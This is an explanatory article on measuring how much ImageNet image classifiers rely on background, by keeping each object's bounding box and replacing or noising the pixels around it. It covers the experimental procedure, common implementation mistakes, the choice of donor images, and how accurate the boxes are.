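# Testing whether image classifiers rely on background: keeping the object's bounding box and replacing or noising the rest

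## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "container ship" or "polar bear". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled photographs. A network that has learned to recognize ships by the water around them will name most ships correctly but may misclassify one in dry dock. A classifier relies on the background to the extent that its answer depends on information about the class in the background when the object stays the same. To measure this, researchers keep the part of a photograph that shows the object, change the rest, and see how far accuracy falls.

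### ImageNet and what training rewards

Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the internet. Researchers usually use the name to mean the part that an annual competition began using in 2010. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, this part has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. A classifier does not learn from the validation images, so researchers can use them to measure its accuracy.

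Each image has one label, although many images show several things. A photograph labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, but the answer "apple" counts as wrong. The competition therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess is correct. Random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.5% and a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%.

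A network turns an image's pixel values into 1,000 scores, one for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the correct label's score relative to the others. The label applies to the whole photograph and does not mark where the object is, and the usual training objective does not penalize using pixels elsewhere. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images can raise accuracy. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass, detecting grass lowers the error.

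Ordinary testing does not reveal whether a classifier relies on the background. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a similar problem, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three features predicted the class equally well in the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only pictures that break the link between location and class can show which rule the network has learned.

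In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a task in which an algorithm must also locate the object, to test whether it learns "the appearance of the target object itself rather than its image context". For this task, annotators drew bounding boxes, the smallest upright rectangles that enclose the visible parts of each labelled object. All the validation images and about 40% of the training images have these boxes.

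Researchers can use an object's bounding box to divide a photograph into foreground and background. The foreground is the labelled object's pixels, though in practice it is often everything inside the box, and the background is the rest. A segmentation mask outlines the object pixel by pixel, so it separates the two more precisely, but it takes more work to draw.

### Three claims about the background

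The statement that classifiers "use the background" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Claim | What the classifier learns from | What researchers test it on |
|---|---|---|
| The background carries information about the class | Backgrounds without the object | Backgrounds without the object |
| The classifier can use that information | Ordinary photographs | Backgrounds without the object |
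| The classifier's answer changes when the background changes and the object does not | Ordinary photographs | The same object with a different background |

Training a network on backgrounds alone tests whether they contain information about the object. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained AlexNet, an early and influential network, on ImageNet backgrounds, and it identified the missing object far more often than chance. But a network trained on whole photographs might never learn to use the background, because it can also learn from the object, which is a stronger cue.

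To test whether a classifier relies on the background, researchers can take one trained on ordinary photographs and show it images with the object removed and the scene kept, which is called the background-only test. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, ran it on 32 pretrained networks by covering the object with a white patch. If the patch hides the whole object, a network that often answers correctly must have learned some link between scene and class. That link may still matter little in normal use, because a standard classifier has to pick a class for any image, even an empty beach, and evidence from a visible object may outweigh everything else.

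The distinction can change which networks appear to rely more on the background. Among the networks that Sehwag and colleagues tested, the more powerful ones did better on backgrounds alone and also lost less accuracy when the background behind an object changed. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the more powerful networks depended more on the scene, while someone who ran only the second would have concluded that they depended less.

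Changing the background while keeping the object comes closest to testing what "rely" means in everyday use. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a classifier labelled a jaybird on a beach background as a sea lion. The wrong label fits the beach, which suggests that the classifier used the background. A classifier may also fail because there is a visible seam around the pasted object, or because the new background contains a second object that it names correctly. In neither case is the error caused by losing the information in the original background.

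Xiao and colleagues compare two altered versions of each photograph. One has a background from another image of the object's own class, and the other has a background from an image of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so editing damage should affect them about equally. The background gap is the accuracy on the first version minus the accuracy on the second. It is a better guide to the use of class information in the background than the total drop in accuracy from the original photographs.

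Accuracy can also miss reliance that is there. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define reliance through the scores. If s(x) is the score of the predicted class for the original image and s(x′) is the score of that same class once a cue has gone, then the classifier relies on the cue when

s(x) − s(x′) > 0.

Suppose the score for "polar bear" falls from 9 to 6 when the snow is removed, and the next-highest class scores 5. The snow contributed a third of the score, but the prediction is still "polar bear", so top-1 accuracy does not change. A drop in accuracy reflects only the images where the score fell enough to change the predicted class.

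### Changing the background while keeping the object

The test is an intervention on the image, and one line describes it. Let x be the original image, and let z be an image of the same size that supplies the new background. Let m be a mask with the value 1 at every pixel inside the bounding box and 0 at every pixel outside. The altered image is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · z,

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Inside the box the second term vanishes and the original pixel remains. Outside it the first term vanishes and the pixel comes from z. Any change of this kind is a box-preserving corruption. The classifier and the correct label stay as they were, so if the answer changes, the pixels outside the box made the difference.

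Real photographs of objects in unusual places avoid the artificial look of a pasted image, but they offer less control because more than the background varies. The CounterAnimal dataset, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, do markedly worse on the uncommon settings. But the bear on the grass is a different bear, and it may be smaller, further away or half hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background cannot be the only reason the models do worse.

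Researchers have mainly used three kinds of z. In image replacement, z is another photograph, the donor image. In noise replacement, z consists of random values from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and nothing of the old scene survives. In additive noise, z is the old background with Gaussian random values added to it. If ε stands for those values, then z = x + ε and the formula becomes

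x′ = x + (1 − m) · ε.

Here the scene remains partly visible, and the spread of ε determines how much of it a classifier can still detect. Sehwag and colleagues mostly filled the background with plain white or textures, and used Gaussian noise as a further check.

The choice of replacement background z affects what a drop in accuracy means. Pure noise removes any help the original background gave. A donor image does too, but it may also add evidence for a wrong class. Psychologists have separated these two effects in people. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) showed volunteers objects on fitting scenes, mismatched scenes and scrambled textures. Volunteers named objects less accurately on mismatched scenes than on scrambled textures, while fitting scenes gave no significant gain over the textures. An earlier study by the same group, however,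 had found that fitting scenes helped and mismatched scenes hurt. Noise plays a similar role to the scrambled textures, but the comparison is imperfect because a classifier has probably never seen a photograph of an object surrounded by noise.

Noise tests of this kind differ from the better-known tests of robustness to poor image quality. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. These corruptions cover the whole picture, so m is 0 everywhere in the notation above, and the noise falls on the object as well as the background. This suits ImageNet-C because it is meant to imitate conditions that cameras encounter, such as low light. But when a classifier fails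 on such an image, we can't tell from the score whether it failed because of the noise on the object, the noise on the background or both.

The same formula is also used for training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method in which a detector finds the object and a program pastes it onto a randomly chosen scene, so that scene and label are no longer correlated in the training images.

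### When reliance is a fault

People also use the background. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, showed 12 volunteers pictures for 80 milliseconds each and asked them to name the object in front. The volunteers were right 77.4% of the time when the scene fitted the object (a priest in a church) and 56.0% when it did not (a priest on a football field). In a second experiment, the researchers removed colour and matched the shapes of the objects, and the gap shrank to 63.0% against 49.7%. These viewing conditions were hard, because people who only glimpse an object have to guess much of it. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks.

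Context can also make a machine more accurate. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, asked people how likely a car or a person was to appear in various empty scenes, and where. They built a model of those expectations and combined its predictions with the scores of two neural networks. This raised accuracy at detecting cars and people by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The gain came from doubtful cases. For example, the combined system accepted a faint match for a car in a street where cars are likely, and rejected a car-like shape on the front of a building. A classifier that ignored everything outside the object's bounding box would lose this benefit.

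When researchers consider a classifier's use of context a fault, they usually call the correlation it relies on "spurious". The statistical definition of a spurious correlation, a link between two things where neither causes the other, is too broad to identify these faults. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, yet the brightness of the night helps predict the tide. Bell and Wang found that researchers seldom apply the causal definition in the machine-learning papers they surveyed. Researchers instead object to a correlation on one of four other grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does social or ethical harm.

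The four grounds can lead to different judgments of the same classifier. Grass is not part of a cow, so a classifier judged on relevance should ignore it. People do use such cues, so a classifier judged on human-likeness may use them too, though less than networks often do. Whether the cue fails on new data depends on where the cows in that data are. The *Spawrious* benchmark (2023) uses another criterion, by which a background feature is harmful if it can trigger a class when the image contains no object of that class. This is a reasonable concern for a system that must detect when no object is present. It is less convincing for a classifier that cannot answer "none of these", because its best option for an empty pasture is to name the animal most likely to be there.

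Box-preserving tests bear most directly on the concern that a classifier will fail on new data, because they deliberately break the link between object and setting. How much this matters in practice depends on how often objects appear in unusual settings. Suppose a classifier loses 20 percentage points of accuracy in such settings. If one photograph in a hundred has an unusual setting, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, and the background may well help by more than that in the other ninety-nine. If the classifier is used in a place where every setting is unfamiliar, it loses the full 20 points.

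In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. The service included "cow" in its top five labels for a cow in a pasture, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal. Few people photograph cows on beaches, so a fault like this can go unnoticed for a long time.

Beery and colleagues also studied camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. Because each camera always photographs the same scene, a classifier can learn the scene along with the animals. They trained classifiers on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. The top-1 error was 19% on pictures taken at those locations on other days, and 41% at nine new locations in the same region. When they trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal's bounding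 box, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so the background outside the box cannot explain the whole failure. Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site, and a rectangular box still includes some of the scene around the animal.

Current wildlife systems reflect this experience. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes the now common design in which a detector first finds the animal and a second network classifies only the cropped region. Cropping removes most of the local scenery, which changes from one camera to the next. One of these systems, SpeciesNet, also filters its answers by geographic location, which is a dependable guide to the species that live there.

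## How is a test set built that keeps the object's box and corrupts the rest?

Cropping a photograph to the object's box, as current wildlife systems do, removes most of the background but also enlarges the object when the crop is scaled up to the classifier's input size. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes this problem for ImageNet-A-Crop, a set of 7,373 difficult photographs that volunteers cropped to the objects. Classifiers did better on the crops, but the larger objects may explain part of the gain.

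An object's size alone can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, erased objects from ImageNet photographs and pasted the contents of each box back into the centre of its own scene at several sizes. With whole images of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 66% correctly when the pasted box measured 112 by 112 pixels and 39% when it measured 56 by 56. To isolate the background, a test should keep the object at its original size and position and change only the pixels around it.

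### The procedure

The steps below turn ImageNet photographs into pairs of images, one untouched and one with a corrupted background. They assume pixel values between 0 and 1 and a classifier that takes 224-by-224-pixel images.

1. Select photographs that have at least one bounding box for the labelled class. Each box consists of four numbers, the pixel coordinates of its left, top, right and bottom edges.
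2. If a photograph has several boxes for the labelled class, either exclude it or keep the pixels inside all of them.
3. Resize the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, and cut out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Multiply the box's coordinates by the same scale factor, subtract the position of the square's top left corner, and trim any part of the box that falls outside the square.
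4. Discard the photograph if the box fills too little or too much of the square, or if the crop has removed too much of the box. Otherwise build the mask m, with the value 1 inside the box and 0 outside.
5. Make the replacement z. For image replacement, choose a donor image, then resize and crop it in the same way. For noise replacement, draw a separate value for every pixel and colour channel from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.5. For additive noise, use a mean of 0 and add the values to the photograph.
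6. Combine the two: x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · z.
7. Clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
8. Normalise x′ and the untouched square x as the classifier expects, usually by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation.
9. Keep x as the pair of x′. Record the box, the name of the donor and the random seed, a number that lets a program draw the same random values again.

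Drawing the noise several times for each image shows how much of a result is due to one lucky or unlucky pattern, and using several donor images does the same for replaced backgrounds. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method with additive noise, but with segmentation masks instead of boxes. It drew the noise ten times for each image at each of seven strengths, which made 350,000 trials per network from about 5,000 test images.

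One way to check the code is to use a photograph as its own donor. Then z equals x and the formula in step 6 returns x, so any difference between the output and the original points to a mistake in the program.

### A worked example

For example, a photograph might be 500 pixels wide and 375 high, with a box from (150, 100) to (350, 300), where each pair gives the distance from the left edge and then from the top. Resizing it by a factor of 256/375, or about 0.683, makes it 341 pixels wide and 256 high. The central square of the resized photograph begins 58 pixels from the left edge and 16 from the top.

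| Stage | Image size | Box, left to right | Box, top to bottom | Share of image inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 × 375 | 150 to 350 | 100 to 300 | 21% |
| After resizing | 341 × 256 | 102 to 239 | 68 to 205 | 21% |
| After cropping | 224 × 224 | 44 to 181 | 52 to 189 | 37% |

The final box measures about 137 by 137 pixels. It covers 37% of the classifier's input, so the test corrupts the other 63%. The box's coordinates are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them outwards is safest because it does not cut off any of the object.

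The crop nearly doubled the box's share of the image because it removed margins that contained only background. A box can therefore pass a size limit before the crop and fail it afterward. In the same photograph, a box from (60, 20) to (440, 355) covers 68% of the original and would pass a limit of 70%. But the central square lies entirely inside that box, so the classifier would receive an unaltered image. The crop can also remove most of an object near the edge. A box from (0, 100) to (120, 300) would lose 72% of its area, and a failure on that image would be weak evidence that the classifier relies on background.

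Suppose a programmer applied the box's original coordinates to the cropped square without mapping them first. The mask would keep a region in the lower right that included only about 15% of the true box. The classifier would then fail on many images because most of the object was missing, but the result would look like extreme reliance on the background.

One way to avoid this arithmetic is to draw the mask on the original photograph, then resize and crop it exactly as the image is resized and cropped. Similarly, the program in *ImageNet 1K Bounding Boxes*, a public code repository, blacks out pixels at the original size before resizing and cropping the result. This is convenient, but resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a thin rim along the box's edge mixes object and replacement.

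The sizes 256 and 224 are common but not universal. For example, *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* used inputs of 600 by 600 pixels for one large network. A test that covers several networks should repeat steps 3 to 8 for each input size, because enlarging finished images for some networks would turn fine noise into coarse blotches.

### Mistakes in the order of the steps

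Most mistakes in the order of the steps raise no error, and normalisation causes several of them. For ImageNet, normalisation usually divides the red channel by a standard deviation of 0.229. If a programmer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 after this step, its strength in that channel on the original scale is 0.25 × 0.229, or about 0.06. This is less than a quarter of what was intended, so the classifier will seem more robust than it is.

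Pasting an unnormalised donor image into a normalised one causes a similar fault. The donor's darkest red value is then equivalent to 0.485 and its brightest to 0.714, so the classifier receives a pale, flat background.

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after normalisation alters the object as well as the background. A normalised value of 0 stands for average brightness, so every darker pixel becomes average, including those inside the box. Without any clipping, the classifier receives values that no photograph can contain.

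If the replacement noise had a mean of 0, half of its values would be negative, and clipping would turn them black. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, clipping affects only about 5% of the values.

Noise also has to be added after resizing. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and the average of several random values tends to lie closer to the mean than the individual values do. In the worked example, each pixel of the smaller image stands for about two pixels of the original, so under simple averaging the noise would lose about a third of its spread. Noise in a larger photograph would lose more, so the strength of the noise would depend on the original image's size.

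Saving the images can also change the pixels inside the box. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files and noted that the compression slightly alters the noisy images. This is a bigger problem when the box must stay unchanged, because JPEG compresses an image in small blocks, and a block that straddles the edge of the box can spread noise into the object. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this, as does regenerating the images each time from the recorded seed.

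Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, derived the random seed for each noise background from the image's file name. This avoids testing two classifiers with different noise on the same photograph, which can happen if the seed depends on the order in which a computer loads the files.

The test needs an untouched copy of each photograph because steps 1 to 4 change the mix of photographs, which makes a published accuracy for all 50,000 validation images the wrong baseline. Comparing the two copies also reveals changes that partly cancel out in the overall accuracy. If a new background turns 150 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right among 1,000 photographs, accuracy falls by 12 percentage points, but the background changed the outcome for 180 images.

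### Which photographs to keep

The builder of a test set has to decide early how to handle photographs with several boxes. Xiao and colleagues accepted only photographs with exactly one box, which excluded relatively few because most boxed images have just one. The program in *ImageNet 1K Bounding Boxes* treats every box of the labelled class as foreground and the space between the boxes as background. The volunteers who made ImageNet-A-Crop drew one rectangle around all the target objects, which is less suitable here because a rectangle around two birds at opposite ends of a photograph may preserve most of the scene. Keeping only one box is worse, because this removes the second bird along with the background and the classifier loses evidence about the object.

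Sehwag and colleagues kept photographs in which the foreground covered between 5% and 70% of the image. That left 31,801 of the 50,000 validation images, or 64%. They set the upper limit because a larger object leaves only a thin border of background, and replacing it is unlikely to change any answer. The lower limit removed small objects such as ping-pong balls. With objects this small, most networks still gave the right answer when the object was masked, and most failed when given only the object.

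Excluding large objects makes the average drop bigger, because they leave little background to change, while excluding small objects makes it smaller, because the networks depended most on the scene when objects were small. There is good reason to exclude very small objects, since a few dozen pixels may not be enough for anyone to recognise one. But a result from the remaining 64% applies to photographs with medium-sized objects, not to ImageNet as a whole.

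Xiao and colleagues used only photographs where cropping removed less than half of the object's box, and almost all passed. For background-only images, they also excluded photographs whose box covered more than 90% of the image, because little but a black rectangle would have remained. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 images in each. They used broad classes because they had too few photographs with boxes to fill the 1,000 standard ones.

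When Xiao and colleagues changed the background, they kept only the object within its outline, rather than the full box. They found the outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. This removed more of the old scene, but they had to drop photographs on which the algorithm failed and check the test set by hand for outlines that had missed the object or kept much of the background. A test that keeps the whole box doesn't need this filtering, but it keeps every error that annotators made in drawing the boxes.

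*Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) describes a benchmark with stricter rules. It uses a photograph only if one subject clearly dominates. The subject's box must be at least twice as large as any other annotated object's, and its mask must cover 10% to 60% of the image in one connected piece and have little contact with the border. These rules make clean composites and leave little doubt about which object the label refers to, but they would also exclude flocks, crowds and half-hidden animals, for which the surroundings may matter more.

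### Choosing a donor image

The easiest donor is a whole photograph from the same dataset, but it usually contains its own object. Fatima and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet tend to sit near the centre and fill about half of the image on average. Suppose the donor's object fills a central square of 158 by 158 pixels, half of the classifier's input. The box from the worked example would hide most of that object, but about 6,200 pixels of it, 12% of the input, would remain visible as a frame around the box.

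A classifier that answers with the donor's class may then be naming this second object. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) also object to using whole donor images in training, because an image with two objects and one label is ambiguous.

One remedy is to choose only donors whose own box will be completely hidden behind the kept object. This needs no retouching, but it favours donors with small objects, which may not be typical. Fatima and colleagues found a weak tendency for classes with smaller and less central objects to have backgrounds that reveal more about the class.

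Donor images can also come from outside ImageNet. Photographs from a scene collection have no ImageNet label, but a picture of a street may still show a car. Textures seem safer, though they are not always neutral. *ImageNet-E* (2023) describes tests with backgrounds taken at random from ImageNet and with patterned templates, including checks, stripes and leopard. Leopard is also one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that pattern may be direct evidence for a wrong answer.

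The most thorough solution is an emptied scene, a photograph from which someone has removed the object and filled the hole. Bersch and colleagues made 1,137 of these from ImageNet photographs and combined them with a library of 12,321 cut-out objects, for about 14 million possible pairings. However, the filled area in every emptied scene was not in the original photograph.

The donor image's class matters as much as its content. Xiao and colleagues measured the background gap using donors from the same class and from random classes, and they also tested donors that always came from the next class in a fixed list. Dogs, for example, might always appear on bird backgrounds. This third condition is the hardest because every background comes from a wrong class.

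The effect of choosing backgrounds from a random class depends on the number of classes. If the draw includes the object's own class, one donor in nine will match the label in ImageNet-9, compared with one in a thousand with the standard 1,000 classes. But many of the standard classes are similar to each other. The dog group in ImageNet-9 combines 116 of them, so a random donor for one breed of dog will come from another breed about 12% of the time, and the lawn or sofa in the donor image may suit both breeds equally well.

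Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of classes by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for them. For each background, they ranked all the classes by distance from the background's class, so a test can deliberately sample near, middling and distant pairings. Because they also resized and moved the objects, they checked whether 18 properties, such as object size and distance from the border, varied with that ranking. The largest correlation was 0.027, so these properties could hardly explain differences between backgrounds.

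Nauen and colleagues take backgrounds from three pools of scenes with their objects removed: the object's own scene, scenes of the same class, and scenes of all classes. The first pool is useful in their method because they move and resize the object. In a test that leaves the box where it was, the object would cover the area it was removed from, and the result would be almost the original photograph.

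### Filling the hole in a donor

Xiao and colleagues filled each hole by tiling, which meant repeating the largest rectangular strip outside the box until it covered the whole image, then copying the part of this pattern that fell within the hole. In the photograph from the worked example, the largest strips are those to the left and right of the box, with 150 × 375 = 56,250 pixels each. The strip above has 50,000 pixels and the one below has 37,500. A program would therefore tile one of the side strips and copy the part between (150, 100) and (350, 300) into the hole.

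Tiling adds only what was already in the background, but the result looks artificial. The filled rectangle also tends to show where the object was and how large it was, and size is a clue to the class. To estimate how much this reveals about the class, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects surrounded by black, so that it could not learn from scenery, and tested it on tiled backgrounds without objects. It classified about 23% of them correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The advantage probably came from the size of the patch.

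Learned inpainting gives a more natural picture. An inpainting network learns from many photographs to fill a missing region with something that fits its surroundings. Fatima and colleagues first gave each bounding box to Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, which outlined the object inside it. They then widened the outline slightly and used an inpainting network called LaMa to fill the region. Without the extra margin, a rim of fur or feathers could remain at the edge and affect what LaMa filled in.

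An inpainting network may put back information about the class, because it has learned which things appear together, and the test is supposed to break that kind of link. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting for this reason. In their example, a network filling in a missing piece of a flower may have learned that an insect is the most plausible filling. If the researchers had just removed an insect, the "empty" scene would again contain evidence for the original class.

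The harm this does depends on the experiment. In a background-only test, an insect painted in by the network would raise accuracy and make the scenery seem more informative than it was. In a test with random donors, the insect would act as a second object and bias the classifier towards the donor's class. Neither error would be visible in the final accuracy.

Automatic filling often produced repeated textures, impossible structures or remains of the object, so Bersch and colleagues selected each region by hand, repeated the filling when necessary, and kept only scenes that passed a visual inspection. This manual work is practical for about a thousand scenes but not for a million.

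Nauen and colleagues automated the check with the help of six trained classifiers. For each photograph, their program makes up to three versions of the object's outline, fills the hole for each one, and keeps the version with the highest score:

score = log P(object) + log(1 − P(scene)) + 2 · log(1 − |r − 0.1|).

Here P(object) is the average probability that the classifiers give to the correct class when shown the cut-out object on grey. P(scene) is the same average for the filled scene, and r is the size of the object divided by the size of the scene. The second term is −2.3 when P(scene) is 0.9, but only −0.1 when P(scene) is 0.1. The last term penalizes very large cut-outs. Finally, the program drops any scene if the network painted 80% or more of it, which removes about a tenth of the scenes.

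This score penalizes background clues to the class as well as traces of the object. A net on a beach suggests volleyball even without a ball, so an outline that happens to remove the net will score better. This is harmless for random donors, whose backgrounds are meant to be neutral, but it is a problem for same-class donors, whose backgrounds are supposed to keep information about the class. The effect is probably modest because the program only chooses among a few outlines of the same photograph.

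None of these methods removes an unmarked object. If a photograph shows two dogs but only one has a box, the other stays in the donor. Xiao and colleagues found such cases in their background-only test images and deleted them by hand.

### ImageNet-BG as a ready-made alternative

Researchers can download a test set instead of building one. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) provides a finished dataset and the Python scripts that produced it. The dataset has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones, all the same size and sorted into folders by quality, type of background, individual background and class. It has no training portion because it is meant for testing.

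The objects come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with segmentation masks. The scripts cut each object out along its mask and place it on a "real" or "abstract" background. The real backgrounds are scenes from the SUN397 collection and surfaces from the Describable Textures Dataset. The abstract ones include plain white, plain black and Gaussian noise. Because the backgrounds don't come from ImageNet photographs, the scripts don't have to fill a hole where an object was removed.

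The toolkit also includes a spreadsheet of human ratings of how well each class transfers to a new background. It covers detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness, and gives each class an overall grade from "bad" to "very good". A seat belt, for example, is graded "questionable". Cut out of a car, it may be little more than a strip of fabric, so a classifier could fail to name it without having relied on the car.

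These grades strongly affect the results. Piekarek and Szyc report that the accuracy of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 80.6% on unaltered images to 66.4% on real backgrounds when they counted all classes. For classes graded "very good", it fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. With the same classifier, the drop was about a third smaller and the baseline almost four points higher.

By contrast, the choice of real backgrounds made little difference. The researchers selected them in three ways, and ResNet-152 lost 11.0, 10.7 and 11.5 points on classes graded "good" or "very good".

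ImageNet-BG measures something slightly different from a test that keeps the whole box. A mask removes the original scenery in the corners of the box, so the classifier has less context. It also leaves a cut-out edge along the object's outline, whereas a box leaves a straight seam some distance away. A study that needs to compare its results with earlier box-based tests therefore cannot substitute the published images for box-preserving ones. It can still use the toolkit's backgrounds as donors in step 5 of the procedure, with ImageNet's own boxes as the masks.

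## How well does a bounding box separate the object from its background?

Few objects are rectangular, so a box that encloses one also encloses some of the scene. A box can also miss part of the object, or a second object of the same class. Background left inside the box makes the measured drop in accuracy smaller, and removing object pixels outside it makes the drop larger.

Background left inside the box can still help the classifier. If the box around a ship includes a strip of sea, a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them may still answer correctly. Accuracy then falls less than it would if all the sea were removed, so the classifier looks less reliant on background than it is.

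If the box cuts off a bird's tail, the test destroys the tail along with the background, and any mistake that follows looks like reliance on background.

Sehwag and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which only some of the ants have bounding boxes. A test that preserves only the boxed regions also erases the unmarked ants, which makes the drop in accuracy larger. A background-only test keeps the unmarked ants, so a classifier may label the image "ant" because it has detected one of them. Both effects make the classifier seem to rely on the background more than it does.

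To limit the effect of such errors, Sehwag and colleagues compared every network with a baseline, ResNet-18, assuming that a bad box affects all networks. The comparison works only if it affects them about equally. If a small ant is left in the background, a more powerful network may recognise it when ResNet-18 does not, and would then seem to have learned more from the scenery. This could partly explain their finding that more powerful networks did better on backgrounds alone.

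### How much background stays inside the box

Let b be the share of the classifier's input that the box covers, and f the share of the box that the object fills. The object then covers bf of the input, so the true background covers 1 − bf. The part of that background inside the box covers b(1 − f). The share of the true background that survives a box-preserving test is therefore

b(1 − f) / (1 − bf).

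The box in the earlier worked example covers 37% of the input. If the object fills 60% of the box, it covers 22.2% of the input, and the other 77.8% is background. The background inside the box makes up 14.8% of the input, or about 19% of all the background. The test leaves that part in place and replaces the remaining four fifths or so.

| Share of input inside the box | Background kept if the object fills 40% of the box | If it fills 60% | If it fills 80% |
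|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 37% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| 70% | 58% | 48% | 32% |

Large boxes are the main problem. When a box covers 70% of the image, nearly half of the background lies inside it and is left unchanged, even if the object fills 60% of the box.

An object's shape and pose determine how much of its bounding box it fills. A ball fills about 79% of its box. A stick ten times as long as it is wide fills the whole box when it stands upright, but only 17% when it leans at 45 degrees.

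Cam, Oksuz and colleagues call this share the mask-over-box ratio in *Generalized Mask-aware IoU for Anchor Assignment for Real-time Instance Segmentation* (2023). They measured it in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with each object outlined, and found that 30% of the boxes were less than half full. In the worked example, such a box would keep at least 23% of the background. The proportion of such boxes may be lower in ImageNet, whose photographs are simpler and more often show one object.

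These figures are pixel counts, and some pixels are more useful than others for identifying the class. The water touching a ship's hull is probably a better clue than a patch of sky in the corner of the photograph. A test that leaves 19% of the background in place could therefore miss more or less than 19% of the classifier's reliance on background.

### How good ImageNet's boxes are

Russakovsky and colleagues describe how paid online workers drew the original boxes. One worker drew a single box, a second checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every object of the class had a box. The organisers mixed in photographs with known answers to catch careless checking.

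The test of the system covered 200 photographs from each of ten categories, including bears, benches and bottles. In 97.9% of the photographs every object had a box, and 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight. The objects without boxes were very small, blurred or in deep shadow. These are good results, but ten everyday categories can't represent 1,000 classes that include many similar breeds and species.

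The 50,000 validation images have 64,058 boxes, and in the average class an object takes up 35.8% of the image. Fatima and colleagues reported a higher figure, half the image. Part of the difference may come from how each group averaged. Photographs with many boxes tend to have small ones, and these photographs count for more in an average over boxes than in an average over photographs.

Fatima and colleagues compared the validation boxes with those of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. The mean intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, was 0.87. Two boxes with the same centre would score this if one were about 7% wider and taller than the other. For the 137-pixel box of the worked example, that is a difference of about five pixels on each side.

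In 139 classes, however, the mean was below 0.8. It is unclear from a low score whether the annotators or the detector made the mistake, or whether the original box was too large or too small, so the direction of the bias in these classes is unknown. Fatima and colleagues conclude that most classes have correct boxes and that few objects remain unmarked in the background. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second, because a missing box around a small extra object may hardly change a class's mean.

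### The 2026 re-annotation

The most thorough check so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) present in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Instead of checking the old boxes, they annotated all 50,000 validation images from scratch, marking objects from any of the 1,000 classes, whatever the image's original label.

Seven trained annotators, none of them experts in the subjects of the photographs, did the labelling. The researchers sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 related groups, such as terriers or birds, so that nobody had to remember every class at once. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its photographs and wrote a working definition of each class. This often showed that a class's name did not match its contents. For example, the class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats and tigers.

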